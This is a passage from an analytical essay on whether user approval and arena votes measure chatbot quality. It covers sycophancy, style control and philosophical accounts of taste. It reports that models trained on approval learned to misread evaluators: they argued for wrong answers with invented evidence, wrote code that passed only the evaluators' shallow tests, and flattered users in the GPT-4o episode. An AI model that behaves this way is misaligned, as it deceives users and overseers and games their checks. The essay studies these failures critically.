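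After training, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The model had become better at arguing for wrong answers, with more consistent reasoning and more plausible invented evidence. In a separate programming experiment, approval rose by 14.3 points, and trained models wrote tangled programs that still passed the few simple tests the evaluators thought to run. On one problem, a trained model's wrong program passed the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's tests.

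Unlike in Gao and colleagues' results, the reward model here still tracked the raters' approval, since real people did approve more often. A better model of their approval would therefore not have helped. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators far less.

This doesn't settle whether approval is quality in subjective comparisons, because the evaluators were trying to judge correctness and earned more when they got it right. Their approval of wrong answers was therefore a mistake rather than a matter of taste, and they would have withdrawn it on learning the truth. The models were also small by present standards, and the evaluators had little time. But the mechanism probably carries over to other requests, since training improves whatever raters notice and neglects or exploits what they can't check. Raters can easily judge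 the wording of a comforting message, for example, but can't easily judge whether the comfort lasts.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

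User approval contributed to the problem both in training and in the decision to launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It trusted the users over the testers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

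It is less clear which gap explains the company's mistake. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If that diagnosis is right, users' initial approval was a poor predictor of their later approval, and the remedy is to collect approval later. The longer account, published on 2 May, also mentions risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health. These risks concern whether the model benefits users, and a user could suffer both harms while remaining satisfied.

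OpenAI did not publish figures showing that the users who had liked the new version changed their minds, and user feedback over that weekend was among the signals that led to the rollback. A defender of approval could therefore describe the episode as a small sample that did not represent a large audience. The defender would find it harder to explain OpenAI's statement that interpreting feedback correctly is "ultimately our responsibility", by which the company claimed the right to overrule its users' approval even when it was sincere.

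### Surge AI's attack on public voting

Surge AI, which sells expert review of training data, argues bluntly that approval is a proxy for quality. It says LMArena's visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and click on the one that looks more impressive, so developers can climb the leaderboard with length, bold type and emoticons. Surge examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

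A commenter in *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a January 2026 Hacker News discussion of the article, pointed out that Surge would gain if developers replaced public votes with paid experts. LMArena has at least as much at stake on the other side. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion that month, according to The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026).

The article gives two examples of bad votes. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan would overflow the round one. In the second example, the winning answer misplaced one of Dorothy's lines in *The Wizard of Oz*. Both votes favoured answers with factual errors, so they are not evidence against the claim that approval is quality in matters such as comfort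 and humour.

They are also weak evidence that voting needs experts. Another commenter observed that anyone could check the film by watching its first half hour and compare the pans using craft paper. The voters lacked effort, though perhaps not all of them, since one user of the site described asking only about niche subjects they knew well enough to spot mistakes. Others doubted that visitors always want accuracy, because some may want entertainment or help winning an argument.

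Surge's 52% disagreement rate is harder to interpret than its examples. If every vote had picked a winner, coin tosses would have disagreed with Surge about as often, yet Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between Arena's voters and experts. Either the 500 votes were unusual or Surge's reviewers were judging something different. In the cake pan example, disagreement shows that the voter was wrong, but if two answers are equally accurate and the voter enjoyed one more, it shows only that Surge's reviewers have different tastes.

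## The view that only qualified approval counts

Surge AI's reviewers rejected about half of the Arena votes they examined. When two answers are equally accurate, it is hard to say what would make the reviewers right and the voters wrong. Perhaps some people are better placed to judge than others. On this view, quality depends on approval, as it does for a joke, but only on the approval of suitable judges in suitable conditions, so a sincere vote can still count for little.

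The best-known version of this view is in the philosopher David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume starts with two common opinions that seem to conflict. One is that feelings about beauty can't be mistaken, because they don't describe anything outside the person who has them. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Hume writes that calling the minor poet John Ogilby the equal of Milton would seem as absurd as saying a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

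Hume's solution is to assess the judges themselves. Someone with a fever doesn't claim to be an authority on flavours, and a reader's taste can be impaired in similar ways. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, and the other good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

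In Hume's story, the key on a leather thong found at the bottom of the wine barrel proves that the two men could taste what the others missed. Whether a hint of leather makes wine worse is still a matter of liking. Hume's test therefore identifies good judges without showing that their verdicts are correct. Chatbot evaluators could borrow the method by including poems with a planted flaw, such as a line that breaks the metre, and giving more weight to the raters who notice it.

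Hume lists five marks of a true judge. Good sense lets a critic see what a work is for and whether its parts serve that purpose. Delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients, like the wine tasters in his example. Practice makes a critic's feelings more exact, and comparison teaches how good a given kind of work can be. The fifth is freedom from prejudice. Few people have all five, and Hume takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

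Hume also asks for calm, attention and more than one reading, because a first reading brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" and some florid writing pleases only at first. A visitor who skims two answers for a couple of seconds meets none of these conditions. But Hume says that a critic of a speech must adopt the position of its intended audience. The audience for a letter of condolence is the bereaved person, who is probably not calm, so Hume's conditions can conflict.

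### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but they disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the acts pious. Socrates thinks the gods love the acts because they are already pious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how the philosopher Crispin Wright turned this into a general question about response-dependent qualities. Write F for a quality, x for a thing and S for a judge. Then

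if conditions C hold, then (x is F if and only if S judges that x is F)

For colour, the conditions C include good light, normal eyesight and attention. People on both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about which half explains the other. Wright argues that careful judgments determine what is red but only detect what is square, because a tape measure can show that a judgment of squareness is wrong.

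Even if informed, attentive readers always preferred the better of two answers, people who accept the qualified view could disagree about whether that preference makes the answer better or is only the best evidence that it is. The practical difference is whether anything else could show that the readers were wrong. A calculation could show that they were wrong about a sum, but probably nothing could do so for a joke. Comfort is harder to classify, because a message that suitable readers find comforting might leave its recipient more anxious a month later.

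Wright puts the conditions at the front of the formula because creating them can change the thing being judged. A red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room turns green when someone switches on the light a judge needs, so a careful judgment gives the wrong answer about its colour in the dark. With the conditions first, the formula covers only things already in good light. Ratings of comfort have a similar problem. Someone who must study two condolence messages side by side may find neither comforting, and that verdict is little evidence of how either would have felt to a person who simply received it.

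Some philosophers tie a thing's value to the response it deserves rather than the response it actually gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that being lovable means meriting love, so being loved is not enough. Some reasons for approval therefore don't count. The entry notes that an incentive to desire something doesn't show that it is desirable. Similarly, paying raters to like an answer doesn't make it more likeable. A compliment in the answer may work somewhat like a payment, for example when a rater approves of feedback on an essay because it called the essay brilliant.

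### What the conditions exclude

Most versions of the view count approval only from judges who are informed, attentive, experienced, free from manipulation and judging in hindsight. The first two conditions rule out the voter who was wrong about the cake pans and a vote clicked after two seconds. Requiring experience rules out the reader who finds a stock phrase moving because it is new to them. Approval won through invented evidence, flattery or pressure doesn't count either, nor does a verdict on a recipe from someone who hasn't cooked it.

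More training or more careful attention doesn't always make a rater's approval a better measure of quality. Food scientists exclude experienced tasters from liking tests because their training would distort the result, and a joke is rarely funnier on the third careful reading. The conditions for judging have to suit the quality being judged, so an evaluator must decide what kind of quality that is before choosing the judges.

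### Answers that change the reader

Manipulation is the hardest of these to define, because an answer can change what a person likes as well as what they believe. Someone who prefers plain prose might ask a chatbot to edit their writing every day for a year. If the edits are ornate, the writer may come to love ornate prose by December and rate as excellent the same edits they would have called bad in January.

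If quality is whatever satisfies the user's preferences, we need to know which preferences count, because a user's preferences may change between January and December. If the December preferences count, a chatbot can raise the quality of its work by changing the reader instead of the prose. But if only the January preferences count, nobody could ever learn to appreciate anything, and the practice and comparison that Hume thought critics needed would be worthless.

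Asking what the writer would prefer with more information doesn't settle the matter, because the writer may know the same facts in both months. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this genuine value change and considers several responses. A system could satisfy the person's current preferences, but that risks manipulating those preferences. It could combine the preferences of the person's past, present and future selves, but then somebody has to choose the weights. Or it could permit only legitimate changes of taste, but there is no obvious way to tell them from illegitimate ones. Current training largely ignores the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers fix the target when they collect the comparisons, so a chatbot keeps optimising for the preferences recorded then while its users change.

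### Standards that come from a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They think an AI system should meet the standards of the role it fills, as a tutor or a doctor should, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A general chatbot fills the role of an assistant, and on their account a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person values. It helps the person understand a hard choice, then leaves the choice to them. It puts the person's deeper values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict, and it may refuse to help harm others.

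Developers usually ask paid raters something specific, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. The raters reply with what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment, which need not match the raters' own preferences. A dog show judge, for example, can give first prize to a poodle but prefer a mongrel as a pet. Such ratings help a model learn a standard that is distinct from the ratings themselves.

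The description fits paid raters better than it fits Arena's visitors, who receive no such instructions. Some visitors may be judging how well the model did as an assistant, and others may just be picking the answer they enjoyed. The assistant role also does not always provide a standard independent of approval. Someone who asks for a funny limerick wants to laugh, so a good assistant in that case is one that pleases the user.

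An assistant's role helps decide whose verdict matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. That is decent evidence of enjoyment, but it doesn't show that an assistant ought to write the stories, and copyright holders might reasonably have a veto. For judgments about harm, developers might choose raters from the groups most exposed to it, either because those people know more about its effects or because fairness gives them a stronger claim. The fairness reason would apply even if they knew no more than other raters.

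In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that developers offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether ambiguous romantic signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, and a rater would probably like it every time, but after several weeks it may be keeping the user from looking at the situation honestly. Developers could instead ask users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Anderson and colleagues think immediate preference is still a reasonable target for coding and summaries.

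The obvious objection to the proposal is that it is paternalistic. Its proponents reply that users would choose the mode, select a role for the chatbot (concierge, collaborator or coach), see brief reasons whenever it pushed back, and keep the power to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. The proposal also still relies heavily on approval. Users have to approve of the mode before it applies to them, and on one suggested measure, the Satisfaction With Life Scale, people would later rate how satisfied they are with their lives instead of rating an answer.

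### Ratings after the result is known

The requirement to look back is one that researchers can test directly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked what happens when raters learn how things turned out before they judge a chatbot's advice. Their argument concerns where a rater's expectations come from. In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

where s is a possible outcome, U(s) is its worth to the user and b(s) is how likely the user thinks it is after talking to the chatbot. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a purchase is worth 1 if the television has it and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot that raises the shopper's confidence from 50% to 95% raises the foresight value from 0 to 0.9 without changing the television. Hindsight replaces b(s) with a probability that the chatbot's words can't influence. If the real chance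 is 10%, the value of buying is −0.8 whatever the chatbot claims.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, as shop assistants. A larger model played the customers and supplied all the training feedback. It rated one version's conversations as soon as the customer had decided what to buy, and the other's only after receiving a simulated outcome of the decision.

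The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two assistants. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features only the assistant could see. After asking questions, the participant decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

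| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

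A leaderboard that collected votes at the end of the conversation would probably have ranked these two assistants about equally. The participants withdrew their own approval when they learned more, so no expert had to overrule them. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' first ratings and how well those participants had actually done.

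In the experiment, each product either met the requirement or didn't. Subjective comparisons, such as between two letters of condolence, have no equivalent check. The method also corrects false expectations but not altered tastes, because both values in the calculation use the same U. For example, a writer who has come to love ornate prose will be pleased with the year's edits in hindsight.

### Tests when nobody knows the right answer

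Economists have long asked people questions that have no answer key. For example, a cleaner river has no market price, so they ask households whether they would vote for a clean-up that raised their taxes by a given amount. Since nobody knows the true value, economists check whether the replies follow expected patterns. Support should fall as the tax rises, and people should value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Economists call the second check a scope test.

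Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied these checks to language models. They had six models advise an imaginary household on a published water-quality survey, with taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year, and collected 16,200 votes. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, even at the highest tax. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score, yet their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people in the original survey. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent but not that they are correct.

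Many of these tests also work for human raters, for whom economists designed them. Evaluators could show people the same pair of answers a week later, or swap the two sides of the screen, and see whether the verdict changes. They could also plant an error and check that approval falls. The crowdworkers who preferred long answers with major mistakes to short correct ones would do badly on that test. Evaluators could also compare ratings with choices, which should agree if both measure the same thing. Other checks apply more naturally to people than to models, because they assume that the respondent has something at stake. Economists ask whether respondents believe the survey will affect anything and whether its format rewards honesty. Both questions are worth asking about a voting site whose visitors neither gain nor lose by their votes.

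Scope tests are harder to transfer. More clean water is worth at least as much as less, but a longer condolence letter may well be worse, even if every sentence is kind. Alexander and Kling can use economic theory to determine what ought to change an answer. No comparable theory covers comfort or style, so evaluators would again have to decide for themselves what is irrelevant, as Messick warned.

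### Who chooses the judges

A similar complaint applies more broadly. The view is circular if it defines good writing as what good judges approve and good judges as people who approve of good writing. An evaluator who wanted a particular chatbot to win could then pick judges who liked it and call them qualified.

Hume replied to this problem that whether someone is a good judge is among the "questions of fact, not of sentiment". People may disagree about whether a critic is prejudiced, but they can argue from evidence. This works well for several of the conditions. Without deciding which answer was better, an evaluator can check whether a voter read both answers, knew the relevant facts, noticed a planted flaw and gave the same verdict a week later. *Response-Dependence Theories* makes this independence a general requirement, because defining the conditions as "whatever conditions produce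 the right verdict" would make the theory true by definition.

It works less well for delicacy and good sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that recent critics accuse Hume of a regress instead of a circle. Deciding whether a critic's responses are delicate enough, and whether the critic has made the right comparisons, also takes taste. Wright found the same problem with moral qualities, using the example of a remark judged "culpably insensitive". A suitable judge must know the facts, pay attention and have sound moral principles, and nobody can check those principles without first answering some moral questions. Evaluators who want sensitive raters for a test of empathy face much the same problem.

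Defenders of this view must also explain why unqualified approval should count for nothing. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who ground values in human responses rarely let all actual responses play that role. If judges only detect quality, some can be excluded because they detect it less accurately. If their approval creates quality, excluding anyone's approval needs another justification. One possible justification is that people reject their own earlier ratings once they know more, as the shoppers did. But the writer who came to love ornate prose also rejects an earlier taste, and that doesn't show that the new one is better.

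Hume accepts that even good judges will disagree. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one good critic may prefer concise writing and another ornate writing. Hume calls such preferences innocent and says that no standard can decide between them. Suppose 55% of fully qualified readers prefer the shorter of two good answers. A leaderboard would rank the shorter one higher, but on Hume's view neither is necessarily better. Some scholars avoid this result by reading Hume's critics as ideal figures who never disagree, but a leaderboard has to rely on votes from real readers.

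Hume's own essay shows that judges who seem qualified can be wrong. In 1757 he thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan as good a writer as Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton. Many later readers have put Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, well above Addison. Hume thought the surest sign of quality was admiration that lasts through changes of fashion, and by that test the educated taste of his time was wrong about Bunyan.

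## Whether style distorts the measure of quality or belongs to it

Most voting sites let anyone vote, and some, including Chatbot Arena, then use style control to subtract the estimated effect of length and formatting. This makes the ranking more accurate if a liking for long, neatly formatted answers is a bias, but less accurate if good presentation is part of a good answer.

### How style control works

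LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). Users had been asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than their experience suggested.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the odds) are simply the gap between the two scores. Style control adds a term for the difference in style. With length alone, it looks like this:

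log-odds that A wins = (b_A − b_B) + g × z

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here z is the relative difference in length between the two answers, and g is how strongly votes are associated with length. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. We divide the difference by the total length because 20 extra tokens are hardly noticeable between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but double the length of a 20-token answer.

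Suppose model A writes 600 tokens and model B writes 200. Then z is 400/800, or 0.5. If g is 0.8, length adds 0.4 to the log-odds, so if the two models have equal scores, A wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)) of the time, or about 60%. A therefore has to win more than about 60% of such contests to get a higher adjusted score than B.

The computer estimates g and all the scores together from the votes. If A always wrote 600 tokens and B always wrote 200, we could not tell from their contests whether A was winning because its answers were better or because they were longer. The estimate has to come from contests where the gap in length varies. If models tend to do better than usual when their answers are longer than usual, g is positive.

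The full version has similar terms for headers, bold type and lists, and rescales each difference so that the coefficients are comparable. In 2024, the coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. The other three coefficients were below 0.04. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient for lists then partly reflected the effect of length.

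### What Arena adjusts for

With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and from 14th to 7th on hard requests.

In 2025, Arena added emoji and tone to the style features it controls for. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labeled the tone of each chatbot's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new controls, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

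Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suspects that many of these answers came from requests such as "Roast me". Someone who asks for a roast wants the chatbot to be rude, so controlling for tone would remove credit for something they asked for.

Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. But in August 2025 Arena returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

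In May 2026, Arena added a correction for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one new type of contest. Being on the left doesn't make an answer better, so this tendency is a bias however one interprets approval. Arena corrects for length in the same way, by adding a term to the regression, so we can't determine from the mathematics whether length is a bias too.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

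AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge each model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily developers could exploit the judge's tendency to choose longer answers. The same GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

Their correction also uses regression, but with a separate length coefficient for each model and a term for the difficulty of each instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and calculate the win rate the model would have had. This narrowed the range of win rates between concise and detailed answers to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

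Dubois and colleagues wanted AlpacaEval to approximate human votes, so the higher correlation is a good reason to use the correction. But the human votes in that comparison were not adjusted for style, so the result shows only that the machine judge's preference for length needed correcting. It doesn't show that the voters' preference did.

### Confounder, mediator or component

Length is not a confounding variable in the strict sense, although LMSYS described it as one. A confounder would affect both which model answered and which answer won. The type of question would be a confounder if visitors chose which models to compare, because people with coding questions might mostly choose model A, and A's win rate would then partly reflect how well it writes code.

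On Arena, the model affects the length of its answer, which may then affect the vote. Length can't affect which model wrote the answer, because the site picks the models. Length is therefore a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and Dubois and colleagues also call it that.

Adjusting for a confounder gives a better estimate of how a model affects votes. But when the site assigns models at random, the ordinary win rate already estimates that effect correctly. Adjusting for a mediator, such as length, instead estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Statisticians call this a direct effect.

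Suppose a teacher's pupils do well in exams because the teacher sets more homework. If we adjust for hours of homework, the teacher may look average. The adjusted result would correctly estimate how the pupils would do if every teacher set the same homework, but it would be a strange basis for deciding whom to promote.

Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" mediator. The adjective matters because knowledge is also a mediator. A model with more medical knowledge gives more accurate medical answers and so wins more votes, but nobody proposes removing the effect of accuracy from the results.

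Style can also be part of quality, as warmth is in a condolence letter. Comparing models with warmth held fixed shows only how well each would console people if they all wrote equally warmly.

The votes can't show whether warmth distracts voters from what they should be judging or is what they should be judging, because its coefficient would be the same in both cases. LMSYS acknowledged part of this problem when it wrote that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

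Evaluators interpret style differently. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, lists citations as a style variable alongside headers and bold type. A citation may make an answer look scholarly, but it also lets a doctor check a dose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) counts loading time as a confounding factor. It found that slower answers won more votes and suggested that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought.

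The most detailed study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models in the French government's arena. Its fullest adjustment covered formatting, length and language. Variety of vocabulary had one of the most stable links with winning. An answer one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold type. The fullest adjustment removes the effect of varied vocabulary, although Zilinskas and colleagues don't call it a bias and many readers would consider varied vocabulary part of good writing.

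Their exploratory breakdown by task, which sorted requests by keyword, suggests that voters reward formatting partly for its usefulness. Code blocks, which set program code apart from ordinary text, were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests but 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. Voters who simply liked decoration would have no reason to favor code blocks on coding requests but not on writing requests.

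### How adjustment can mislead

Adjusting for length could produce the wrong ranking even if everyone agreed that length is not itself a quality, because longer text often has more substance. For example, a cake recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer than one that leaves it out.

Suppose two models both write answers long enough to give z = 0.5 against their opponents. The first uses the extra length for useful steps, which win votes, and the second for padding, which wins none. Arena's method applies the same g to both, so if g is 0.8, each loses 0.4 from its score, or about 70 points on the published scale. The second model loses these points even though its padding never won it a vote. Length-controlled AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient, which would spare the second model but still penalise the first for its useful steps.

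In the French votes, extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. We would expect this if extra words in a short answer often supply something missing, while those in a long answer mostly repeat or elaborate.

In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, people voted on the results, and the agents trained their chatbots further after seeing the votes. One chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 between the two rounds, and its deficit against NVIDIA's own chatbot shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. The chatbot may have improved in other ways too, but a 61-token answer has little room for substance, so some of the gain probably came from the content of the added text.

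Adjustment also goes wrong when something unmeasured affects both length and the vote. Randomly assigning models doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't randomize length. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation for a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better. Refusals may also cause this problem, since "I can't help with that" is short but usually loses because it is a refusal. If the regression attributes some of those losses to length, a model that often refuses gets a higher adjusted score for being brief.

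Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit a correction for length. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers won 3.7% of the time. A simple length correction raised this to 25.9% because it attributed their losses entirely to length. Limiting how much the length term could explain lowered the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

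Scale AI's correction for loading time raises a similar problem. Some models take longer because they reason before answering, which can improve the answer. When loading time was the only control, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 2nd place to 7th. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the correction would have removed some of that benefit.

### What randomised edits would add

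In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. In a simple trial of bold type, the site would toss a coin to decide whether to show an answer with or without the bold. Since the coin alone decides the formatting, any difference in win rates must be an effect of the bold type.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did something similar with machine judges in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, made a copy of each without it, and asked each judge to choose between the two versions. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, versions with bold type had a win rate of 89.5% and versions with emoji 86.75%, counting ties as half a win. Their data on human voters were only observational. Bold type appeared in 7.6% of the answers people preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected, but the preferred answers may also have been better in other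 ways.

In the French votes, bold type was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Formatting may matter less once voters have seen more of what each model can do, or the two groups may differ in other ways, since visitors choose whether to continue. A trial with people could also test these explanations, and Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomising the formatting in both kinds of conversation.

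Length and tone are much harder to randomise. Lengthening an answer from 200 tokens to 600 means adding or repeating something, so the effect of length can't be measured on its own. Researchers often ask a language model to rewrite an answer with one attribute changed, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits intractable and uses approximations. *RATE* (2024) tests for unwanted changes by having the model rewrite the answer again to reverse the edit. If the first rewrite changed only the intended attribute, the scores should return to their original values.

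A perfect trial would show that bold type wins votes, but not whether it should. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. If bold type helps voters find the main point, its effect on their votes reflects a real benefit. A site could test this by quizzing readers on the content of versions with and without bold type, which would give it a measure of quality separate from their approval.

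### Prolific's HUMAINE study

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* is one of the largest attempts to separate substance from surface appeal in people's votes. Participants talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them, then compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and choose an overall winner. By June 2026, the study had collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models from 23,707 people in the UK and the US.

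Prolific distinguishes preference from taste. A preference is a choice, which researchers can count and average, while taste is the ability to choose well by recognising that an answer "is actually good rather than merely liked". This resembles Hume's view, but Hume looked for taste in a few good critics, whereas Prolific keeps the general public's votes and tries to work out which features of the answers led people to vote for them.

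The analysis uses scores that a language model gave to features of each conversation. The table shows odds ratios, the factor by which an answer's odds of winning rise when it scores one standard deviation higher than the other answer on a feature. The within-model figures also control for each model's overall strength, and the last column converts them into win rates in an otherwise even contest.

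| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio within models | Win rate within models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Prolific also compared how often the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery with how often a less effective but longer or more flattering answer won. The first outcome was 2.49 times as common as the second.

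It then built a "taste board", which ranks the models after removing the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. This ranking had a 0.99 correlation with the ordinary one, but a few models moved noticeably. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 9th to 6th.

Prolific concludes that the public has better taste than critics assume, but warns against using the votes uncritically for training. A ranking shows only relative positions, so it would not change if every model became more flattering at the same rate.

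These results are encouraging for people who trust votes, but they depend heavily on the language model's scores. "Substance" means what the model judged to be effective, and style strongly affects such models' judgments too, as the experiments with bold type showed. If the model also detects effectiveness more reliably than flattery, flattery's odds ratio will be closer to 1 than it should be, and substance will look relatively more important than it is.

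The finding about length is surprising, because longer answers tend to win elsewhere. In RSI Arena's first round, for example, they won 72% of decisive votes. The difference may be because HUMAINE measured how wordy an answer seemed rather than how many words it had. Prolific says that a language model estimated the scores for surface features. It also says that long answers win when they are more complete and lose when they are empty. If so, the finding is only evidence against padding.

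Prolific's explanation of the sycophancy figures seems to be backwards. Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But if weak models flattered most, flattering responses would lose more often, and controlling for model strength should have raised the odds ratio. Instead, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.12, which suggests that models that win more also flatter more. Whether they are popular partly because they flatter remains an open question.

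The list of surface features also reflects a decision that Prolific made before counting. Prolific calls a feature a distractor if it wins votes, has almost no correlation with substance, and still wins votes after controlling for substance. Sycophancy meets all three conditions. Engagement and attention to the user's situation also win votes after that control, but Prolific counts them as components of taste because they add to quality independently. The same result therefore counts against sycophancy and in favour of engagement. Prolific can defend the distinction by pointing out that sycophancy's correlation with substance is only 0.04, but a good joke may also do nothing to achieve the user's goal.

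The participants' own ratings can't settle what should count as substance, because a single factor explains 65% of the variation in their five answers. Prolific calls this a halo effect, in which people mostly form one overall impression of which model they liked, then give similar answers about task performance, style and trust. The 65% isn't comparable to the accuracy of Prolific's best predictions of the winner, which were right about 66% of the time, although Prolific thinks the similarity is probably no coincidence. A coin toss would predict 50% of winners while explaining none of the variation.

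A model's rank can also change a lot even when two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.99, because many models have similar scores. In the French study, ratings with and without a control for formatting had a correlation of 0.985, yet Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th.

Prolific also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells access to verified participants and evaluation services, and its annualised revenue was about $350 million in April 2026, according to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*. A finding that ordinary people reward substance suits Prolific, much as a finding that public votes are unreliable suits Surge AI. Prolific calls the taste board experimental and says its shifts show direction rather than precise size. Outsiders can't check the scores or try a different list of surface features, because Prolific withholds the conversations to stop developers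 from training on them.

### What adjustment can settle

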